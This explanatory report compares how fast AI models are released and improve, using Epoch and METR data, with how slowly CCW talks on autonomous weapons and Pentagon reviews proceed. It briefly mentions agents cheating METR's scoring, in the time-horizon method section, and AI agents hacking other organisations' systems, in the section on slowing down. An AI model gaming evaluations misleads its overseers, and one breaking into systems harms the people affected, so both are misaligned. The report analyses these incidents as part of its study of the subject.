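# AI Development Speed and the Pace of Arms-Control Review

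## What are the two cycles, and why compare them?

In arms control, states agree to limit how they develop, build, hold or use weapons, a process that usually takes years. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its parties gave themselves until 2028 to work on an instrument covering autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Companies now release new general-purpose AI models weeks or months apart, so several generations of models will probably come out before that work is finished.

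"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly said in August that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and moving further ahead of regulation, as ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. All three were pressing for new rules, so their statements are arguments as much as observations. Testing their claim needs care because neither cycle has a single length.

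### How developers build and release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Work on one starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text, code and images and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that material well. In 2023, this already took thousands of specialised chips running for weeks at a time, according to the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

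In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the network further on a smaller, selected set of material and on feedback about its answers, so that it follows instructions and works through problems. The developer then tests what the model can do and how it could be misused, and releases it. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run or alter the model. After release, the developer can improve the model with more post-training or new tools, without repeating the costly first stage.

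An AI development cycle is the time from starting work on a model to releasing it and starting on its successor. The stages overlap, since a company may be pre-training one model while it tests another. Several companies also compete, so releases across the industry can come weeks apart even if each model took a year to build. A claim that "AI moves in weeks" can therefore refer to the time it takes to build one model, the time between one company's releases, or the time between releases across the industry.

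The release clock measures the time between releases. Anyone can calculate it from announcements, but it is the least informative of the three clocks because a company can split one advance into several releases or delay releasing a finished model.

The capability clock measures growth in what models can do on a fixed test. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Researchers report how long this horizon takes to double. Another measure is how much computation developers need to reach an old level of performance. For ImageNet, a standard image-recognition database, Lamberth and Scharre cite a halving of the computation needed every nine months between 2012 and 2021. The clock's speed depends heavily on which test the researcher picks, but not on whether companies package the gains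 as one release or ten.

The fielding clock runs from a model's release to its use by armed forces. Buying, security approval, integration with existing equipment and training all take time, and a developer may replace a model before a defence ministry has approved it. Software updates can shorten the wait by letting engineers change a system already in service, which Lamberth and Scharre point out is far quicker than building another missile. The spread of models can shorten it too. Open-source equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, OpenAI's text and image generators, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and any state or armed group with modest hardware could then begin fielding them.

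The fielding clock probably matters most for arms control, since treaties mainly govern what armed forces hold and do. The "weeks or months" figure in the November contrast comes from the release clock.

### How states make and review an arms-control treaty

A treaty goes through seven stages, and the CCW offers an example of nearly all of them.

| Stage | What states do | Example from the CCW |
|---|---|---|
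| Mandate | Authorise talks and fix their subject, length and aim | The 2013 decision to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons |
| Negotiation | Bargain over the text | None yet, at least in name, on autonomous weapons |
| Adoption | Settle the final wording, by vote or by consensus | The convention itself, 10 October 1980 |
| Signature | Declare that they intend to join | From 10 April 1981 |
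| Ratification | Accept the treaty as binding, often after a vote in the legislature | 128 parties so far |
| Entry into force | Begin to be bound, once enough of them have ratified | 2 December 1983 |
| Review | Meet at intervals to examine how the treaty works and decide what to do next | Seventh Review Conference, November 2026 |

The conference in the last row takes place every five years. Human Rights Watch stressed this interval in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) because a missed conference causes such a long delay. The CCW also decides by consensus, so the parties adopt a decision only if none of them objects.

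All the talks on autonomous weapons so far belong in the table's first row. In 2013 the parties only asked the chair to convene experts informally to discuss the questions that such weapons raised, according to the mandate reproduced in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2023 they instructed the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a CCW report (2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In November some delegations objected to "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

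Over thirteen years, the wording has moved slowly from discussing to formulating to developing. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. If they recommend a binding protocol, states would still have to adopt, sign and ratify it, then wait for it to enter into force, so any binding rule would come some time after 2028.

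States can move faster with a political declaration, a public promise that, unlike a treaty, is not legally binding and does not need ratification. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement on responsible military AI, as Computer Sweden reported in *Toppmöte om militär AI gav vaga resultat*. But researchers and human rights experts complained that the statement left out AI-guided drones and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. States can also use declarations alongside a treaty. In a working paper for the CCW (2025), states urged every other party to endorse a political declaration on protecting civilians in urban warfare.

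A confidence-building measure is an even less demanding step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of a misreading without limiting anyone's weapons. Examples include notifying a rival of a military exercise and exchanging data.

Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms-control agreement has had little effect on whether restraint lasts. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement on missile exports, has had some success. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind. Their argument rests on selected cases and falls short of proof, but it is reason enough not to assume that slower instruments, such as treaties, are stronger.

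### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry that rules come too late is older than modern AI. Its best-known version comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can easily change a technology's course early on, when it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct later, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

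Lawyers use a related term, the "pacing problem", for the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast legislators and regulators can revise the rules. More frequent reviews should help if pace is the problem, but if Collingridge is right, they may only lead diplomats to write the wrong rule sooner.

The history of arms control has examples of that. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The 1907 Hague Convention prohibited bombing "undefended" cities, on the assumption that air defences would work much better than they did. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets was a mistake in the other direction, since it covered a type that police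 forces now use widely, partly because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander.

Lamberth and Scharre, who collect these cases, count over 15 meetings between 1868 and 1938 at which the leading military powers discussed arms control. That is an average of one every five years or slightly more often, close to the CCW's current pace, so long gaps between conferences can hardly be the whole explanation. The rules failed because the drafters guessed wrong about how the weapons would work in war.

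Acting early has also succeeded. States banned biological weapons and blinding lasers, and kept nuclear weapons off the seabed, before armed forces relied on any of them. A weapon may be easier to give up before anyone depends on it for defence, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma.

### When a mismatch matters

A difference in speed matters only if something the rule depends on changes between reviews.

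The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows how a rule can stay the same while the technology changes. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power or any other technical property, so its meaning does not change as lasers become more powerful.

A compute threshold is a rule that applies when the computation used to train a model exceeds a stated amount. Its drafters use computation as a stand-in for capability. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition on ImageNet, it will halve between six and seven times over a five-year review cycle. A developer could then reach the capability that once sat at the threshold with about a hundredth of the computation. The threshold would still be in force but would miss the models it was meant to cover. Image recognition is an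 old and narrow case, and the rate for frontier models may differ, but the mechanism is the same.

Some rules would fail too quickly for any review to help. If a permitted system differs from a banned one in its software, a state can pass an inspection and install the banned version after the inspectors leave. Fixing that would require continuous monitoring or limits on hardware that an update cannot alter, and even annual review conferences would not be enough.

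### Weapons, decision support and frontier models

What a rule depends on also varies with the kind of system, and discussions of "military AI" often run three kinds together.

Autonomous weapons are the CCW's subject. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally characterises them as weapons combined with other technology so that the whole system can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no person steps in. States have not agreed on a treaty definition. Because the draft characterises these weapons by function, it excludes a drone whose pilot picks every target remotely. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, as Anews notes; a sensor and a preset target description can be enough. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that the user will probably not know exactly who or what the weapon will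 strike. International humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the conduct of war, already applies to all of these weapons.

Decision-support software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans, and leaves the decision to a person. As long as that person really decides, the software seems to fall outside the experts' wording, however much it shapes the attack. The instruments that do cover it are broad and non-binding, such as the Hague statement and the US State Department's political declaration on military AI.

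Frontier models are mostly civilian products. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and think banning all military use of it would be as impractical as banning industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century. But the general abilities that make a model useful in an office could also help someone mount a cyber, chemical or biological attack. So far, governments have dealt with these models mainly through domestic law and export controls, including the October 2022 US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The CCW's experts have no mandate over frontier models.

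The November contrast therefore compares a forum on autonomous weapons with the release dates of frontier models. A new model changes the experts' task only when someone builds it, or techniques learned from it, into a weapon. For example, a model's release does not change how an existing munition finds its targets by a preset signature.

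## Are AI development cycles getting shorter?

AI companies release models more often than they did in 2023, and since about 2024 the models have improved faster on tests that a computer can mark. Outsiders rarely learn when a company started work on a model, so it is harder to establish whether each one takes less time to build.

### Release dates

The dates below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The left half of the table covers OpenAI's numbered GPT models, and the right half covers Opus, a line of large models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

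| OpenAI model | Released | Days since previous row | Anthropic model | Released | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | – | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 877 | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 448 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
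| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 |

Most of the apparent drop in OpenAI's wait between numbered models, from 877 days to an average of 56, comes from how the company chose to name its models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, and if it had sold o1 as "GPT-5" the table would look quite different. The Opus column also leaves out a model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released twelve days after Opus 4.8 and which scored higher than Opus 5.

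A fairer method is to ignore names and count only the OpenAI models that, at release, beat every earlier model from any company. Epoch ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests into one number. After GPT-4, OpenAI took 392 days to release its next record-setter, a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. From then until GPT-5, its record-setters came 81 days apart on average. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the average was 52 days. The gaps have therefore shrunk by about a third since 2024, far less than counting by version number would give.

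The change is starker across the whole industry. GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days, and no later model has held it for 100 days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses Epoch's data, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

Some of those changes are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a new leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as new tests come in. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the edition that ran to June, but Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 in the September edition.

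The Decoder interprets the pattern as a sign of fiercer competition, with advances that come faster but are smaller. That fits the numbers, and staggered releases by several companies can produce the same pattern even if none of them is developing AI faster.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of the capability clock is the time horizon, published by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their METR co-authors (2025) proposed it because a high test score is weak evidence of what a model can do in practice.

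*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act step by step, makes six attempts at the same task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring.

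METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln t)}}$$

Here *a* rises with the agent's overall ability, and *b* sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the 50% time horizon is *e*^(*a*/*b*). An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculates how long they take to double.

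The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works alone. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

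METR's human completion times reflect how long a newcomer would take, because its tasks come with full instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company or its code. Someone who has worked on a project for years would often finish equivalent work sooner.

### Has the doubling time fallen?

Ziegler and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced part of its task set and recalculated its estimates.

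| Period | Doubling time, old set (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, using old scores for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in the later periods, which is good evidence that the acceleration is real. But the switch to new tasks also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, with no change in the models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

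The 89-day figure is the fastest in the table but also the least reliable, because it covers the shortest period and METR gave no margin of error for it. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so all the January figures warrant some caution.

Later accounts give about four months, close to the 131-day figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes the four-month rate to METR's original plot, but the original paper gave seven months.

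Doublings of the time horizon are also not all equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed METR's tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

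That could inflate the recent rate, since GPT-4 started at about three and a half minutes and later models had to cross this easy stretch. One way to check is to measure only the progress after that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and METR's range for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which would put the doubling time anywhere from 76 to 182 days. Even 182 days is a little shorter than the seven-month average.

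The human timings are another possible source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

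An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test. The longest tasks also have the least human data. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

### What happened when the models outgrew the test

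In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and it was running out of them. A horizon above 16 hours is therefore good evidence that the model is very capable, but weak evidence of whether the doubling time has changed again.

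METR also struggled to keep up with new models because each evaluation takes at least a week or two and it does not have the staff to test everything. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate.

One response is to set much longer tasks. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a test that gives a model weeks to rebuild a real computer program from scratch, sometimes with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model had scored 56% by early July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

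METR published its own update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that require judgement and that a computer cannot simply mark. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did noticeably worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

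The likely reason for the split is that developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer at once. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. METR's doubling times therefore measure the kind of work on which fast progress is most likely.

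### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index is a useful check because it does not depend on timing people. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. The first group gained 6 points a year, and reasoning models have gained 14. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The two analyses share much of their data, so they are hardly independent evidence that progress sped up.

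METR's time horizons are better for that purpose, and Epoch found that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Researchers using different tests therefore found a speed-up in the same year, around when reasoning models arrived.

Since then the index has risen at a steady rate through the summer of 2026. Released models improved faster after 2024 than before, but they did not keep accelerating. This conclusion depends somewhat on the scale, because a one-point gain at 160 may not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain at 130.

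### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, progress could accelerate. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies, which choose what to count. OpenAI, for example, reports "strong progress" towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028, which is a target rather than a measured result.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to information about training and computing power, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*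 reported a figure of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and roughly estimated that the use of AI accounts for 80% of it. If the effects simply add up, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was, which is a large effect but not a doubling. Researchers there still use the models mainly as assistants and direct the work themselves.

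Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's faster coding doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If individuals are 12 times as productive but the company's gain is only twofold, something other than individual output is limiting the company's progress.

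Anthropic's formal estimates were closer to METR's. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has been steady, apart from one jump at Mythos. That would explain why Epoch finds a straight line while METR finds a doubling.

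Outsiders cannot check the central claim. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

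METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast by comparison. METR also thought the pace could rise further as Anthropic automates more of its research. It saw no sign of a major obstacle over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

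The two organisations also differ over whether the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. If METR is right, a company with full access to its own data could not tell promptly that its pace of development had changed.

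### The case that the charts exaggerate

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all these measures mislead because real work is messier than any test. In November 2026 he compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that the models managed far shorter tasks in practice than the charts imply.

He and METR mostly agree on that point. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and in its follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic checks.

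His claim about growth is the more serious challenge. At an 80% success rate, the length of research tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. If that continues, AI's capability at useful work would lag well behind its capability on tests.

A few months of data from one company cannot show whether AI development is accelerating. Growth below an aggressive forecast may still be fast, and people tend to give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which could hide some of the improvement. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So the strongest evidence for acceleration comes from a different company than the strongest evidence against it, and the two companies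 measured different things.

### Slowing down by choice

A company can also lengthen the cycle on purpose. After AI agents hacked into other organisations' systems in several incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

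METR was inside Anthropic at the time, so the call can be compared with the company's work. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The essay did not visibly slow the company within those weeks, but it called for a joint effort, and one company slowing alone would not have met that request. ETV Bharat adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors give a company reasons to maintain its pace.

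All three models were still unreleased when METR reported on 5 November. Someone watching only public announcements would have missed them, while Anthropic's researchers were already using them to build their successors. A pause in releases therefore does not show that development has paused. Confirming a slowdown would require information about training runs, which METR had only because Anthropic voluntarily gave it access.

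### Which clock has sped up?

The release clock has certainly sped up, both at OpenAI and across the industry.

AI capabilities very probably began improving faster in 2024 on work that a computer can check. Reasonable estimates of METR's doubling time since then range from three months to a little over four, compared with seven months over the longer record. There is too little evidence to estimate a rate for work that needs judgement. A second acceleration since October 2025 is plausible at Anthropic, but the case for it rests on one investigation whose key evidence is secret, and Naam's data from OpenAI point the other way.

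The full AI development cycle is still the hardest to observe. Anthropic finished three training runs in about four months, which shows that it overlaps its projects but not how long each model took.

None of this evidence bears on the fielding clock.

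## How fast do new models reach military use?

A commercial chatbot can reach US military offices within months of a decision to adopt it. A new weapon that depends on AI takes years to build, test and approve, but engineers can change its software much faster once it is in service. This makes arms control harder, because states mostly examine a weapon before they field it.

### From contract to user

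A model goes through up to six steps to reach military use. A defence ministry signs a contract with the developer. Security officials approve the computer system that will run the model, and engineers connect it to military data or to a weapon. Testers then check how it performs, instructors train the people who will use it, and commanders put it into service. A model used as an office assistant can skip most of the integration and testing that a weapon requires.

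In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. The site opened with a government version of Google's Gemini and free training for all employees, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025). Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reports that almost 1.7 million people had used it by early July. That is more than half of the department's roughly three million personnel in seven months.

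Someone who has used the site once does not necessarily depend on it. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of* reports that early users praised the site for writing memos and making slides, but that some doubted it was more than an ordinary office tool.

The next two chatbots took longer. On 20 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described a plan to put Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the department's classified and unclassified networks. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both went live on 31 August (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). ChatGPT was nearly two months late, and Grok arrived more than seven months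 after the plan became public. In those seven months, OpenAI released four numbered models to the public.

Both chatbots run at Impact Level 5, a security rating that allows sensitive but not classified information. The wait may be partly due to the approval needed to run software on a military network. An official has to accept the risk in writing, and the evidence can fill many pages. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is testing AI agents that would do some of this paperwork, so its managers evidently regard it as a bottleneck.

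### The 30-day target

The Department of War's leaders want new models much sooner. In a memorandum signed on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose future models.

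OpenAI's recent numbered models came out 56 days apart on average. If the department fielded each one exactly 30 days after release, it would have the newest model for 26 of every 56 days, a little under half the time, and would be one model behind for the rest.

Hegseth ordered a schedule that makes 30-day deployment possible, not a 30-day deadline for every model. His order doesn't distinguish between a chatbot and a model inside a weapon, though the two involve very different work.

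The memorandum lists security approvals, testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" that slow fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where a model does not behave as its users intend. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. A company that refuses those terms could lose the ability to supply the armed forces, however quickly it releases models.

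The August launch is weak evidence on whether the department is meeting the target. "ChatGPT Mil" and "Grok for Government" are product names, and the model behind a product can change while the name stays the same. Adding a new supplier is also harder than updating a model from an approved one. But in June, five months after Hegseth's memorandum, the White House evidently still saw a gap between the models available to the public and those available to security agencies' staff. President Trump ordered the agencies to close it and gave them 120 days to update their buying procedures, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

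The American experience is a poor guide to China's, because China's forces buy from different companies under different rules and could be faster or slower. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon, which is a similar ambition but not evidence of how long a model takes to reach a unit.

### Reviews before a weapon enters service

A weapon faces legal and safety reviews that an AI office assistant does not. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no time limit, does not require states to publish the result, and does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The United States has not joined the protocol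 but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

The US Defense Department's separate rule for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, adds a second review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered system before formal development begins. The system needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

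The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or request operator input.

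The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and published a major revision in January 2023. That gap of just over ten years is about twice the interval between CCW review conferences, even though the Pentagon could revise the directive without any other government's consent.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the department's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and would change more often in future. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reported that Senator Joni Ernst complained at the same hearing that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive's drafters had not planned for. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due in September, and it is unclear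 whether the department has issued it. US law requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know before the public does.

The administration is also trying to shorten the reviews themselves, beginning with counter-drone weapons. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memorandum that generally gives lawyers 10 days to review such a weapon once they have the information they need, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approvals to operate tested systems are meant to take days or weeks instead of months, and officials can grant interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

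The 10-day figure leaves out testing the weapon and gathering the evidence, which could take far longer than the legal review. Counter-drone weapons are also a fairly easy case because they target machines and probably raise fewer legal questions than weapons that attack people. Their timetable is a poor guide to how quickly a government could properly review an autonomous weapon that attacks people.

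### Software updates and new weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the usual example of how quickly weapons can now change. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the speech it covers, Hegseth said more generally that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it."

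The casualty estimate shows how much drones matter, but it does not measure how often either side revises them. Such a measurement would have to distinguish small changes from large ones. If jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, for example, engineers might write software that lets the drone follow its target for the last few hundred metres without the link. They could install it on drones already at the front, provided the camera and processor are good enough. They might instead fit a different radio, which means getting parts to the units. Or they could switch to a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, as both sides have done. Jamming cannot cut that link, but the drone needs a different design and a supply of cable.

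All three respond to the same countermeasure, and a report that "drones change every few weeks" could refer to any of them. Only the first happens at software speed. It may also matter most to a lawyer, because the new software has moved part of the attack from the pilot to the machine without changing how the drone looks. Changing the radio or adding a cable leaves the pilot in control.

### When the model changes after the review

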